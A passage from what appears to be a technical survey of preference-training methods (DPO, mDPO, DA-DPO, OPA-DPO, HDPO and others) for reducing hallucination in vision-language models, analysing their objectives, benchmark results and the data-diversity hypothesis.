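Every method slightly improved results on TextHalu-Bench but reduced accuracy on KIE-HVQA by 12 to 16 points. Ordinary DPO reduced the number of correct answers on KIE-HVQA by a third, and OPPO, the least harmful method, reduced it by more than a quarter.

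Zou and colleagues believe the prompts are partly responsible. KIE-HVQA's prompts are much longer than those of ordinary text-reading tests and contain many instructions. The researchers think training a small model to hallucinate less may slightly weaken its ability to follow such instructions, even if it reads the image better. The TextHalu-Bench scores fit this explanation, since they show no general loss in reading text.

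But the main experiments don't vary the length of the prompts, so they don't test the explanation. The two benchmarks also differ in their images and in the answers they require. The training might have made the model more cautious about damaged text, or encouraged short answers that don't fit the required format. Zou and colleagues warn that such training can make a model more cautious but worse at recognition.

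A broad loss of ability seems less likely, because the trained versions stayed within one point of the base model on two general benchmarks, MMBench and MMMU. However, *DA-DPO* (2026) reports that preference training reduced hallucination but weakened general abilities in its experiments, so the side effects may vary with the data and the model.

A direct test would use the same questions and documents with short and long versions of the instructions. If the trained model lost accuracy only with the long version, that would support the explanation. A second test could fine-tune the base model on the preferred answers alone. A similar loss of accuracy would suggest that the new training examples caused the problem and that the comparison with rejected answers was not needed.

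## Explanations from analysis of the training objective

Preference training reduces errors in captions more reliably than it improves answers to questions, and in the document test with long prompts it lowered accuracy. Researchers have proposed four explanations that concern the training itself. The model may learn the preferences from the text alone, gain nothing from using extra context, learn mostly from easy pairs, or fail to learn from answers it would be unlikely to write itself. Researchers developed these explanations mainly for errors in the model's own output. None of them tested an explanation on the task of checking a given paragraph or conversation for errors, so applying the explanations to that task is an extrapolation.

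### Learning the preference without the image

DPO compares two answers to the same image and prompt, and the model may be able to tell them apart by their wording alone. Suppose many rejected captions in the training data mention a mouse next to a laptop. The model can lower the loss by mentioning mice less often, whatever the photograph shows. It then makes fewer errors on photographs of desks without a mouse, but it is no better at telling whether a mouse is there. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026) makes the same point about models that read pathology slides. The question alone makes one answer more likely than the other, so the loss can fall without the model using the slide.

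In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested this by training Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small open model, on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the images and once without. The two versions got similar grades on MMHal-Bench, so the images added nothing measurable. But even with images, DPO raised the average grade only from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6, and a test of 96 questions could miss a small contribution from the images.

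Their remedy, mDPO, adds two terms to the loss. Write the score of an answer $y$ to image $v$ and prompt $q$ as

$$r(v,q,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid v,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid v,q)}$$

The image term keeps the preferred answer $y_w$ fixed and changes the image:

$$L_{\mathrm{image}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(v,q,y_w) - r(v',q,y_w)\big)$$

Here $v'$ is a random crop of less than 20% of the photograph. Because the answer is the same on both sides, the model can't lower this term by learning which wording to prefer. The other term is an anchor:

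$$L_{\mathrm{anchor}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(v,q,y_w) - \delta\big)$$

With $\delta = 0$, the setting in the experiments, the anchor pushes the preferred answer's probability above its starting value, which ordinary DPO doesn't do. In the earlier desk example, the log-probability of the preferred caption rose by 1 and that of the rejected one fell by 3. If they had instead fallen by 1 and 5, DPO's loss would be the same, but the anchor term would rise from 0.64 to 0.74.

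The table compares the methods on MMHal-Bench, AMBER's descriptions and Object HalBench, which uses CHAIR to check captions of 300 images. The last three columns are percentages.

| | MMHal-Bench grade | Object HalBench, captions with errors | AMBER, descriptions with errors | AMBER, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B | 2.11 | 43.0 | 64.9 | 75.6 |
| DPO | 2.28 | 44.3 | 58.9 | 74.1 |
| mDPO | 2.96 | 27.0 | 37.7 | 67.4 |
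| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2.19 | 54.7 | 34.7 | 51.8 |
| DPO | 2.14 | 49.0 | 34.5 | 55.1 |
| mDPO | 2.39 | 35.7 | 24.5 | 52.4 |

The image term accounts for most of the gain. Without it, 40.3% of Bunny's Object HalBench captions contained errors, compared with 34.3% without the anchor. The error rate was about as high, at 40.7%, when Wang and colleagues kept the image term but used an unrelated photograph as the second image instead of a crop. An unrelated photograph is probably too easy to recognise as wrong.

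All these tests use short prompts, and most measure what the model generates. The MMHal-Bench questions that assume something false about the image come closest to testing how a model judges a text. Bunny's average grade on them was 0.83 before training, 1.50 after DPO and 4.17 after mDPO. The gain from mDPO in rejecting false statements is large, but it comes from about a dozen questions, because this is only one of MMHal-Bench's eight question types.

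Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, point out a flaw in the image term. The derivation of DPO relies on the term $Z$ cancelling because both answers have the same input. With two images it doesn't cancel, and the exact loss would also contain

$$\beta \log \frac{Z(v,q)}{Z(v',q)}$$

mDPO leaves this out, which shifts the target by an unknown amount for each pair. Deng and colleagues put both images into one prompt and tell the model which one to answer about, so that $Z$ is the same for both answers. They also edit photographs to make a false detail true, for example by adding a mouse to the desk. The flaw doesn't mean that mDPO fails, and its results suggest that the approximation is useful.

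In *Language Bias in LVLMs*, Chen and Li (2026) measured reliance on text directly by tracking how much training raised the log-probability of an answer with the image and without it. If the gain is 3 with the image and 4 without it, the image adds 1 less to the answer's log-probability than it did before training. When they trained LLaVA-1.5 on the RLHF-V data, preferred answers gained more without the image than with it. Their version of DPO already included an anchor like mDPO's, so an anchor alone doesn't solve the problem. They also tracked rejected answers, but this finding concerns only the preferred ones. The image could still help to separate the two if it had lost even more influence over the rejected answers.

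Chen and Li then added a penalty for gains made without the image, which lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench by 27%. Wu, Wang and He (2026) also report in *PEA-DPO* that models often fail to distinguish an image from a copy without its critical content.

Only one of these experiments used passage-length input. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026), researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with DPO on 1,834 pairs, each made up of a factual question and a picture of a passage that supports a false answer. In the test, the model received conflicting evidence as text and as a picture. Before training, it strongly favoured whichever came last. DPO slightly weakened this preference when the picture came last, but strengthened it when the text came last. The model thus learned to follow misleading pictures less, but not to weigh the two sources evenly. However, these were pictures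 of text, and every picture in the training data was misleading.

Other results suggest that neglect of the image is only part of the problem. In the document test with long prompts, mDPO, despite its image term, lost slightly more accuracy than ordinary DPO. Lee's analysis of another model's captions also suggests that RLAIF-V, at least, learned something that depended on the image.

### Context that does not strengthen the preference

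In *Context Blindness in DPO*, Ko, Park and colleagues (2026) examine a different input, which they call "context". It is an accurate description of the image that they add to the prompt, not a conversation history or a text for the model to judge. They argue that this description should make the model prefer the right answer more strongly, but that DPO does not require this.

Let $S$ be the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score. Contextual preference gain is the increase in $S$ when the prompt includes the description $c$:

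$$\mathrm{CPG} = S(v,q,c) - S(v,q)$$

Suppose $S$ is 0.4 for the desk captions, both with and without the note "The desk holds a laptop, a blue mug and a lamp". The gain is zero, but the DPO loss on the prompt with the note is still 0.51. In principle, the loss can fall to zero even if the note contributes nothing.

Ko and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-2B with DPO and two of its variants, then measured the gain on 2,000 examples from the training data. The gains clustered near zero for all three methods. Among several models, those with a higher gain hallucinated less.

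The derivation supports a weaker conclusion than "context blindness", the paper's term for this. $S$ measures change from the reference model, so a gain of zero means that the description helps the trained model as much as it helped the reference model. The trained model may still use the description, even though training has not taught it to use the description more.

Their method, context-calibrated DPO, has the loss

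$$L = L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(v,q,c) - \lambda_c \log \sigma(\mathrm{CPG}) + \lambda_u L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(v,q)$$

The middle term rewards a stronger preference when the description is present. The last term trains the model to prefer the right answer without the description too. Otherwise, the model could increase the gain just by getting worse when the description is absent. The weights $\lambda_c$ and $\lambda_u$ are between 0.3 and 0.5.

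The baseline is the Sentinel method, which uses DPO with the descriptions in the prompt. The table also includes DPO on the same pairs without the descriptions. HallusionBench has 1,129 short questions and measures accuracy, so higher scores are better. All figures are percentages.

| | Object HalBench, captions with errors | AMBER, descriptions with errors | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52.7 | 35.5 | 46.9 |
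| DPO without descriptions | 27.4 | 25.5 | 47.8 |
| DPO with descriptions | 5.9 | 14.9 | 47.5 |
| Context-calibrated DPO | 4.8 | 13.8 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 16.1 | 35.5 | 51.1 |
| DPO without descriptions | 6.0 | 39.9 | 51.4 |
| DPO with descriptions | 2.5 | 17.5 | 51.6 |
| Context-calibrated DPO | 1.6 | 16.1 | 52.1 |

Adding descriptions to the training prompts made a large difference even with ordinary DPO. The new loss then reduced errors only slightly, from 2.5% to 1.6%, or about three captions on 300 images. Adding only the middle term, which directly rewards the gain, left LLaVA's rate at 5.9% and raised Qwen2-VL's to 3.5%. A higher gain is therefore not enough to reduce hallucination.

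Accuracy on HallusionBench stayed within about a point of the base models for all these methods. In the same comparison, RLAIF-V scored 35.4%, more than 11 points below LLaVA-1.5-7B. This is another case in which a method that greatly improves captions does badly on questions.

Ko and colleagues also found that the gain rose as they added sentences of accurate description. This is the only measurement here that varies the length of the prompt, but it concerns how strongly the model prefers one answer to another, not whether it can find an error. Unlike these descriptions, the text in a test such as LongHalQA may be wrong, and models did badly in MMHalSnowball because they trusted a false description. Training a model to rely more on descriptions in the prompt could make that problem worse.

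One variant of the method might help with this. The researchers replaced the description with one from another training example instead of removing it, so the model had to prefer the right answer despite irrelevant text. The error rate matched the main version's on Object HalBench (1.6%) and was slightly higher on AMBER (17.1%). The researchers did not test this variant with a misleading conversation.

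### Too many easy pairs

*DA-DPO* argues that preference training concentrates on pairs of captions that are easy to tell apart, so the model learns little about small errors. A rough impression of a photograph is enough to reject a caption that describes a kitchen instead of a desk, but rejecting one that adds a mouse to an otherwise accurate description requires a closer look. This would matter for long descriptions, where a single wrong detail may be surrounded by correct ones.

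To test this, the researchers set aside a tenth of a preference dataset and split that tenth into four groups by estimated difficulty. During DPO training, preferred answers in the hard groups kept scoring lower than those in the easy groups.

Their method estimates difficulty in two ways. CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image, scores both answers, and a large difference between the scores marks an easy pair. LLaVA-1.5-7B provides a second estimate from the difference in log-probability between the two answers. The researchers convert each difference to a number between 0 and 1, average the two with weights based on how often each model ranks the pairs correctly, and add 1. The result, $\hat\beta$, lies between 1 (hardest) and 2 (easiest), and goes into the loss:

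$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\hat\beta\,\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)$$

The researchers describe this as giving easy pairs less weight, but that is true only later in training. The size of a pair's update is proportional to $b\,\sigma(-b\,u)$, where $b = \hat\beta\beta$ and $u = \Delta_w - \Delta_l$. With their setting of $\beta = 0.2$, the easiest pairs start with twice the weight of the hardest. At equal $u$, the easiest pairs have less weight than the hardest only once $u$ exceeds about 4.4, and at $u = 10$ they have about 30% as much. The model thus learns easy pairs quickly at first, and the method then limits how much further $u$ grows for them.

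The table gives results for three base models. SEED-Bench contains general multiple-choice questions about images, and GQA contains short questions that require reasoning about a scene. The figures for POPE and for AMBER's questions are F1 scores, and the rest are percentages.

| | AMBER, descriptions with errors | POPE | AMBER questions | SEED-Bench | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 36.4 | 85.8 | 74.7 | 66.1 | 62.0 |
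| DPO | 35.7 | 84.3 | 83.9 | 57.8 | 45.3 |
| DA-DPO | 28.0 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 64.8 | 59.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 33.9 | 86.9 | 88.6 | 67.5 | 63.0 |
| DPO | 45.7 | 86.0 | 85.5 | 53.5 | 60.9 |
| DA-DPO | 32.2 | 85.6 | 87.3 | 61.4 | 61.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 70.4 | 87.2 | 90.6 | 75.8 | 59.6 |
| DPO | 59.0 | 86.1 | 91.9 | 73.7 | 55.0 |
| DA-DPO | 51.8 | 86.0 | 91.7 | 75.6 | 59.2 |

DPO lowered accuracy on SEED-Bench by 2 to 14 points for all three models, and the new method recovered much of the loss. The drop is the clearest evidence here that preference training can make multiple-choice answers less accurate. However, the questions are short and don't require the model to find an error in a text.

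Part of DA-DPO's improvement over ordinary DPO comes from a larger $\beta$. The DPO row for LLaVA-1.5-7B uses a released model trained with $\beta = 0.1$, while DA-DPO's effective $\beta$ is between 0.2 and 0.4. With $\beta = 0.2$, ordinary DPO scored 58.5% on GQA, close to DA-DPO's 59.8%. On SEED-Bench, DA-DPO beat ordinary DPO at each of four settings, so a larger $\beta$ doesn't explain that gain.

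Two further experiments give mixed support to the explanation. If easy pairs cause the harm, removing them should help, but LLaVA-1.5-7B scored only 50 to 52% on SEED-Bench after the researchers removed 10%, 25% or 50% of them. The researchers suggest that filtering also discards useful variety. In the other experiment, they divided the data into quarters by difficulty and trained a separate model on each. With CLIP's estimate of difficulty, the model trained on the hardest quarter made object errors in 41.3% of captions, compared with 52.7% for the model trained on the easiest. With LLaVA's estimate, the two rates were nearly equal, at 46.7% and 46.3%.

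The method may also work poorly on long texts, because CLIP accepts only a limited amount of text and the researchers cut off the rest. If two long answers differ only near the end, CLIP receives the same text for both and can't distinguish them, even if the error is obvious. In a smaller experiment with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, DA-DPO lowered the POPE score from 88.6 to 80.6, so its benefit for short questions doesn't extend to every model.

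### Preferred answers the model would not write

In many preference datasets, people or a stronger model wrote or corrected the preferred answers. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, argue that a model learns little from such answers if it would almost never produce them itself. They call an answer on-policy if the reference model gives it a reasonable probability, and off-policy if that probability is close to zero.

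Their argument starts from the penalty in the reinforcement learning problem behind DPO. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid v,q)\,\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid v,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid v,q)}$$

If the reference model's probability for an answer approaches zero while the new model gives it a fixed positive probability, the divergence grows without limit. The best solution therefore can't include an answer that the reference model would never write.

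In practice, a language model gives every answer some probability, so the limit is not absolute. But DPO can stop learning from a pair too early. Suppose the preferred answer has a log-probability of −80, and training raises it to −50 while the rejected answer stays the same. With $\beta = 0.1$, the pair's weight falls to about 9% of its starting value, even though the model is still extremely unlikely to write the preferred answer.

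Any particular long answer is improbable, so a low total probability is not a problem in itself. Yang and colleagues therefore averaged log-probabilities over tokens when they examined 200 answers that GPT-4V had heavily revised. Ordinary DPO barely changed these averages.

Their method, OPA-DPO, first brings the corrected answers within the model's reach:

1. The model answers prompts about images.
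2. GPT-4V corrects the errors, changing as little as possible.
3. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model the corrected answers and a set of reference answers.
4. DPO starts from this fine-tuned model, which also serves as the new reference model.

The DPO stage also includes mDPO's image term and anchor. LLaVA-1.5-7B made errors in 34.7% of AMBER descriptions before training. After training on 4,800 examples, the rate was 23.2% with the supervised step alone, 22.6% with DPO alone, and 11.6% with both. The supervised step therefore made DPO more effective, as the explanation predicts. These results are for long outputs from short prompts.

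The answers to yes-or-no questions changed differently. The table shows results for POPE's adversarial questions, in percentages. The study reports accuracy and precision, and the last three columns can be calculated from them because half the objects asked about are present.

| | Accuracy | Precision | Yes ratio | "Yes" to present objects | "Yes" to absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84.9 | 89.1 | 44.7 | 80 | 10 |
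| Supervised step only | 82.5 | 95.4 | 35.9 | 68 | 3 |
| OPA-DPO | 82.6 | 95.6 | 35.7 | 68 | 3 |

The model wrongly accepted fewer absent objects but also missed more that were present, and its accuracy fell by 2.3 points. Yang and colleagues describe this as a slightly conservative strategy. Nearly all of the change came from supervised fine-tuning on the corrected answers, before any comparison with rejected ones. A lower yes ratio after training that includes DPO is therefore not always caused by DPO.

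The on-policy argument explains poor learning from caption pairs better than it explains poor discrimination. RLAIF-V takes both answers in each pair from the model itself, so it should not have the problem of off-policy data. Yet in Lee's tests, RLAIF-V improved captions without improving discrimination on POPE.

Yang and colleagues also show examples in which the prompt assumes something false, such as a request to describe a girl's outfit in a picture of a basketball. The base model and the model trained with ordinary DPO go along with the request, while the OPA-DPO model rejects it. The researchers show only a few selected examples with short prompts and give no success rate.

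### One wrong detail in a long description

Suppose developers train a model on pairs of captions and then show it the desk photograph with a 130-word description. The description is accurate except that it includes a black mouse beside the laptop. Option A says the description matches, and option C says there is no mouse. The model picks A both before and after training.

Let $M$ be the log-probability of C minus that of A, so the model prefers C when $M$ is above zero. In this invented case, training raises $M$ from −2 to −1.5. Each explanation for the small change suggests a different test:

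| Explanation | Change to make | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model learned from text alone | Edit a mouse into the photograph | Training raises $M$ equally for both photographs |
| Training did not reward the use of context | Add an accurate list of the objects to the prompt | The list raises $M$ by the same amount before and after training |
| Easy pairs dominated | Replace the mouse with an obvious error, such as a dinner table in place of the desk | Training helps with the obvious error but not with the mouse |
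| The preferred answers were off-policy | Fine-tune on the preferred captions before DPO | $M$ rises much more than with DPO alone |

The description is correct for the edited photograph, so A is the right answer. If $M$ for that photograph rises from −3 to −2.5, training has added 0.5 in both cases, and switching photographs still changes $M$ by only 1. The model would then be more likely to reject descriptions in general, as in Lee's yes-matching test. If it had learned to look for the mouse, $M$ would have risen for the original photograph and stayed low for the edited one.

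Giving the model a list of objects tests its use of context, but doesn't explain why it fails without one. In LongHalQA, the photograph is the only accurate evidence, so the context explanation barely applies to the standard form of the test. A false list would be a useful control, because a model that merely relies more on the prompt would then do worse.

The obvious error should still sound natural. If the error were a horse on a desk, a model could reject it without using the photograph, and the effect of easy pairs would be confused with the effect of learning from text. Both errors should also appear at the same point in descriptions of the same length.

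To test whether off-policy answers are the cause, the developers can first check the training data. The explanation is plausible if the average log-probability of the preferred captions barely rose during DPO. They would also need a model trained with only the supervised step, since that step alone changed the answers on POPE. The problem should largely disappear if the training pairs have the same form as the test, because the preferred answer is then a single letter, and the reference model is unlikely to give that letter a near-zero probability. If DPO still failed with such pairs, something other than off-policy answers would have to be the cause.

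More than one of these results could appear at once. Pairs that the model can tell apart from the text alone are also easy pairs, so a model trained on them might fail both the edited-photograph test and the small-error test.

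## Experiments that vary the preference data

Most preference data pair a short prompt with captions or brief answers. If a model mainly learns what its training examples contain, it should learn little from these pairs about judging a paragraph or a conversation, and more varied pairs should help. This is the data-diversity hypothesis. Pairs can vary, for example, in task format, prompt length, number of turns and kind of error.

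No published study appears to have tested the hypothesis directly by adding preference pairs about long texts and then retesting the model on LongHalQA or a similar benchmark. Existing experiments vary the data in other ways, and many also change the amount of data.

### What a direct test would need

A direct test would need judging pairs as well as ordinary caption pairs. In a judging pair, the prompt contains a text to check. For the 130-word description of the desk, the preferred answer would be option C (there is no mouse) and the rejected answer would be option A (the description matches).

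Researchers could train copies of one base model on three datasets:

- caption pairs only
- caption pairs and judging pairs about descriptions and conversations
- caption pairs and other varied pairs, such as short questions and dialogues, but nothing in LongHalQA's format

If only the copy trained on judging pairs improved on LongHalQA, practice with the format would explain the gain. If the copy trained on other varied pairs also improved, variety itself would have helped.

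The datasets would have to be the same size, because size alone has a large effect. In *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026), LLaVA-1.5-7B made object errors in 38.6% of its captions after training on 600 pairs, 12.2% after 5,200 and 10.6% after 10,900. Over the same range, coverage on AMBER fell from 48.3% to 37.8%. A researcher who added 5,000 dialogues to 5,000 captions could easily mistake the effect of more data for an effect of dialogues.

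Half of the judging pairs should contain accurate texts. Otherwise, training could raise the binary score just by making the model answer "no" more often, since only 38.1% of the discrimination texts in *LongHalQA* (2024) match their images.

Researchers could adapt conversations from *InterMT* (2025), a dataset of human preferences about multi-turn conversations that mix images and text. It was built from 15,604 seed questions. Annotators judged the helpfulness of both single turns and whole conversations, so researchers would still have to add errors about the images and questions about those errors.

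### Gains that follow the training format

In *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Model via Hallucination-targeted Direct Preference Optimization*, Fu, Xie and colleagues (2025) note that a model's gains seem closely related to the format of its preference data, which supports the hypothesis. Their example is SeVa, a method whose pairs are mostly questions about images with short answers. The table compares SeVa with three other methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B. HDPO is Fu and colleagues' own method. The first two columns are F1 scores on short questions, and the last two are percentages of captions with errors.

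| | POPE | AMBER questions | COCO captions with errors | AMBER descriptions with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 86.1 | 74.5 | 51.2 | 35.1 |
| SeVa | 86.8 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 35.6 |
| CSR | 87.0 | 76.0 | 19.6 | 16.9 |
| HA-DPO | 86.9 | 78.2 | 37.2 | 29.9 |
| HDPO | 86.8 | 84.1 | 16.6 | 15.8 |

SeVa raised the AMBER question score by almost 10 points but did not improve captions. CSR improved captions but had little effect on the question score. HDPO, in the same table, does not fit this pattern, because it trains only on image descriptions and still equals SeVa on both sets of questions. With the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, the results are closer to what the training format would predict, as SeVa raised the AMBER question score from 73.0 to 84.8 and HDPO raised it to 81.2.

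The methods also differ in the number of pairs and how their developers made them, so the table can't isolate the effect of the format. Fu and colleagues do not list yes ratios, so some of the gains on AMBER's questions may come from a shift towards answering "no".

### Long captions and misleading descriptions

HDPO combines about 22,000 preference pairs of three kinds. The preferred answers are existing high-quality descriptions, most of them by GPT-4V, and each kind of pair has its own method for producing the rejected answer:

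- **Visual distraction (10,000 pairs).** The model describes the image using only the 500 image tokens to which it pays the least attention.
- **Long captions (6,000 pairs).** The model extends the beginning of an accurate caption until it makes mistakes.
- **Conflicting text (6,000 pairs).** The prompt starts with a false description of the image, and the rejected answer is what the model writes when this misleads it.

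To build a long-caption pair, Fu and colleagues start with a description of more than 300 tokens and remove its last two sentences. They add a phrase such as "In addition", so that the model doesn't stop early, and ask it to continue. They then append the continuation and ask again, for three rounds in total. In the desk example, the rejected caption might start with the same accurate description of the laptop and the mug, then add a mouse, a chair and a bookshelf that are not in the photograph.

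These pairs have long answers but short prompts. To test them, the researchers asked for descriptions of AMBER's images "in 800 words". LLaVA-1.5-7B made errors in 45.1% of these descriptions. HDPO lowered the rate to 26.4% without the long-caption pairs and to 21.4% with them, so about four fifths of the improvement came without any long-caption pairs. The first version of the paper, by Fu, Xie and colleagues (2024), also lists coverage, which was 54.4% for the base model and 54.7% for HDPO, so the model did not reduce its errors by naming fewer objects. This test of long output does not measure whether the model could find an error in an 800-word description by someone else.

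The conflicting-text pairs are more relevant to the question because their prompts contain a false description a few sentences long. In the matching test, LLaVA-1.5-7B described 200 images, GPT-4o-mini changed details in the descriptions, and the researchers put the altered text before a new request for a description. The table gives the results in percent. The coverage figures come from the first version of the paper, which did not include the model trained without conflicting-text pairs.

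| | Descriptions with errors | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 85.1 | 36.3 |
| HDPO without conflicting-text pairs | 84.7 | n/a |
| HDPO | 52.0 | 49.5 |

This is the best evidence for the data-diversity hypothesis. The pairs with false descriptions protected the model against a false description in the prompt, while the other two kinds gave almost no protection, even though they greatly reduced errors in ordinary captions. Fu and colleagues do not mention replacing the pairs they removed, so the full method probably had 6,000 more examples. The extra data is unlikely to explain the result, since about 16,000 pairs of the other kinds had lowered the error rate by only 0.4 points.

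The test still measures generation, and its misleading texts come from the same procedure as those in the training data. The result shows that a model can learn to resist a particular kind of false text when its training includes examples of it. Adversarial instruction tuning had a similar effect with misleading dialogue. Neither experiment shows that the model could point out what was wrong with the misleading text.

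Fu and colleagues also tested training with fewer kinds of pairs. With only the conflicting-text pairs, 51.2% of captions on COCO contained errors, about the same as with no training, but the F1 score on AMBER's questions rose from 74.5 to 78.1. Adding the long captions cut the share of captions with errors to 28.4% and left the F1 score nearly unchanged at 78.9. Adding the visual-distraction pairs as well cut the share to 16.6% and raised the F1 score to 84.1.

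The long-caption pairs helped with captions and hardly at all with questions, as the hypothesis predicts. The visual-distraction pairs helped with both, although they are also descriptions. The dataset probably grew at each step, which may explain some of the gains, since more data improved the results in a separate experiment even when the proportions stayed the same. The order in which the pairs were added may also matter, because the researchers did not test each kind alone.

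### Training on dialogues

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Multi-level Preference for MLLMs*, included conversations in their preference data. Of their 11,000 training examples, 2,000 are dialogues with several rounds. GPT-4V wrote the questions and a set of answers, and four other models wrote alternative answers. Human annotators chose the best answer and discarded the example if even that one contained a hallucination. The other 9,000 examples are detailed captions and data from two earlier preference datasets.

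The method's main idea is to rank more than two answers per prompt. In the standard version, each prompt has a reference answer and answers from LLaVA models with 13, 7 and 2 billion parameters. The researchers assume that the answers get worse in that order, but an automatic check compares their wording with the reference and corrects some of the rankings. The four answers form six pairs, and the training loss is the sum of the DPO losses for all six, plus a term that raises the probability of the best answer.

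To test the result, the researchers built MRHal-Bench, which has 105 dialogues of two to five rounds, with about 314 questions in total. The model answers each question in its own words, with the earlier rounds as context. GPT-4 grades the answers much as it does for MMHal-Bench, which has single questions. The table compares results on the two tests. Silkie is a version of Qwen-VL-Chat trained on VLFeedback, which has 80,000 examples with prompts from nine datasets.

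| | MMHal-Bench grade | MRHal-Bench grade | MRHal-Bench hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2.01 | 3.38 | 32% |
| POVID | 2.69 | 3.46 | 28% |
| Multi-level preference, 7B | 3.17 | 4.07 | 20% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 2.70 | 3.71 | 27% |
| Silkie | 3.02 | 3.71 | 30% |

POVID and Silkie improved much more on single questions than in dialogues, where Silkie did not improve at all. Zhang and colleagues' model, which was trained partly on dialogues, improved on both. These results are consistent with dialogue pairs being needed for dialogue gains, but Zhang and colleagues did not train a version without the 2,000 dialogues. Their model also had more comparisons per prompt and a different loss.

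Their other experiments suggest that it mattered a lot which answers were compared. The best version trained with only two answers per prompt scored 3.71 on MRHal-Bench. Another two-answer version, which compared the 13B model's answers with the 2B model's and left out the reference answers, scored 3.37, no better than the untrained model. These versions presumably used the same prompts, including the dialogues. If so, including dialogues in the training data is not enough to improve answers in dialogue.

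On POPE's short questions, the training raised the yes ratio from 42.2% to 48.0%, while average accuracy barely changed, from 86.9% to 87.1%. These figures imply that the model said "yes" to 85% of the present objects, up from 79%, and to 11% of the absent ones, up from 5%. In the adversarial setting, accuracy fell from 85.5% to 83.1%. So although its dialogue scores improved, the model did not clearly get better at telling present objects from absent ones.

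### Varied and narrow data of equal size

The studies of dialogues and misleading descriptions leave open whether dataset size explains some of the gains. In *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024) held size fixed by training LLaVA-1.6-7B with DPO on 5,000 pairs at a time. They first compared three public datasets, VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V, and then changed the components of VLFeedback one after another.

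The comparison of prompts used a varied set from all nine of VLFeedback's source datasets and a narrow set from only LLaVA-Instruct, which the base model had already seen during supervised fine-tuning. For both sets, the preferred answers came from a mixture of models, and GPT-4 made the rejected answers by putting realistic errors into the preferred ones.

The second column of the table gives scores on a version of MMHal-Bench in which the grader, GPT-4o, also receives the image. LLaVABench measures the general quality of open-ended answers.

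| | POPE | MMHal-Bench with image | LLaVABench | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 86.4 | 2.75 | 80.9 | 68.1 |
| VLFeedback, 5,000 pairs | 86.3 | 3.00 | 83.1 | 68.0 |
| POVID, 5,000 pairs | 88.2 | 2.93 | 81.9 | 71.8 |
| RLHF-V, 5,000 pairs | 84.4 | 3.35 | 72.1 | 64.7 |
| Varied prompts, inserted errors | 85.6 | 3.33 | 86.7 | 68.7 |
| Narrow prompts, inserted errors | 87.6 | 2.96 | 86.6 | 70.4 |

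Varied prompts gave a better grade on MMHal-Bench, while narrow prompts gave a better POPE score and higher coverage. The two were level on LLaVABench. On POPE, the only discrimination test in the comparison, the model trained with varied prompts did worse than the model without preference training. Amirloo and colleagues conclude that new prompts offer no substantial benefit.

This is evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis, in which any extra variety helps. It is weaker evidence about long texts, because the prompts varied mainly in their source and neither version was designed around finding errors in paragraphs or conversations. The narrow prompts were also more familiar to the model, which may explain why it did well with them.

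Small differences on POPE also need careful interpretation. The researchers checked 100 of the answers that POPE had marked wrong and found that the label was wrong or debatable in as many as 20. They also don't report yes ratios, so the two-point advantage of the narrow prompts could partly come from a change in how often models answered "yes".

Training on all of VLFeedback, the varied dataset, raised the LLaVABench score to 90.6 but lowered POPE to 81.8, more than four points below the score with a sample of 5,000. Testing only the full dataset would have suggested that varied data harm discrimination, but the sample of equal size left the POPE score almost unchanged.

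Using preferred answers from many models instead of one also made little difference. With the narrow prompts, training on answers from many models gave a POPE score of 87.6, compared with 87.5 for answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B and 86.8 for answers from GPT-4V.

### Reward models and unfamiliar pairs

Another experiment by Amirloo and colleagues tests discrimination more directly. They trained reward models and measured how often the models scored the preferred answer higher on pairs not used in training. Like a model tested on LongHalQA, a reward model judges a complete text that it did not write, but it returns only a number and does not identify what is wrong. The table shows accuracy in percent for reward models based on LLaVA-1.6-7B, where chance is 50%.

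| Training data | POVID pairs | RLHF-V pairs | VLFeedback pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| POVID | 99 | 34 | 59 |
| POVID and RLHF-V | 97 | 68 | 63 |
| VLFeedback | 76 | 53 | 82 |

The reward model trained on POVID was almost perfect on POVID's own pairs and worse than chance on RLHF-V's. Likewise, with LLaVA-1.5-7B as the base, a reward model trained on RLHF-V ranked only 12% of POVID's pairs correctly.

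In POVID, the preferred answer is an original text and the rejected one is a version that GPT-4V altered, whereas in RLHF-V the original is rejected and a human correction is preferred. Amirloo and colleagues suspect that the reward models learned to recognise whether a text was original or edited. Such a model would score the wrong answer higher whenever the roles were reversed, which would explain the scores below chance.

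Training on both datasets removed most of this problem, raising accuracy on RLHF-V's pairs from 34% to 68%. Accuracy on VLFeedback, whose pairs were in neither dataset, rose only from 59% to 63%. Mixing two kinds of pairs therefore helped mainly with those two kinds. The model trained on VLFeedback did best overall on unfamiliar pairs, but it had several times as much training data as the others. Its accuracy on RLHF-V's pairs was still close to chance.

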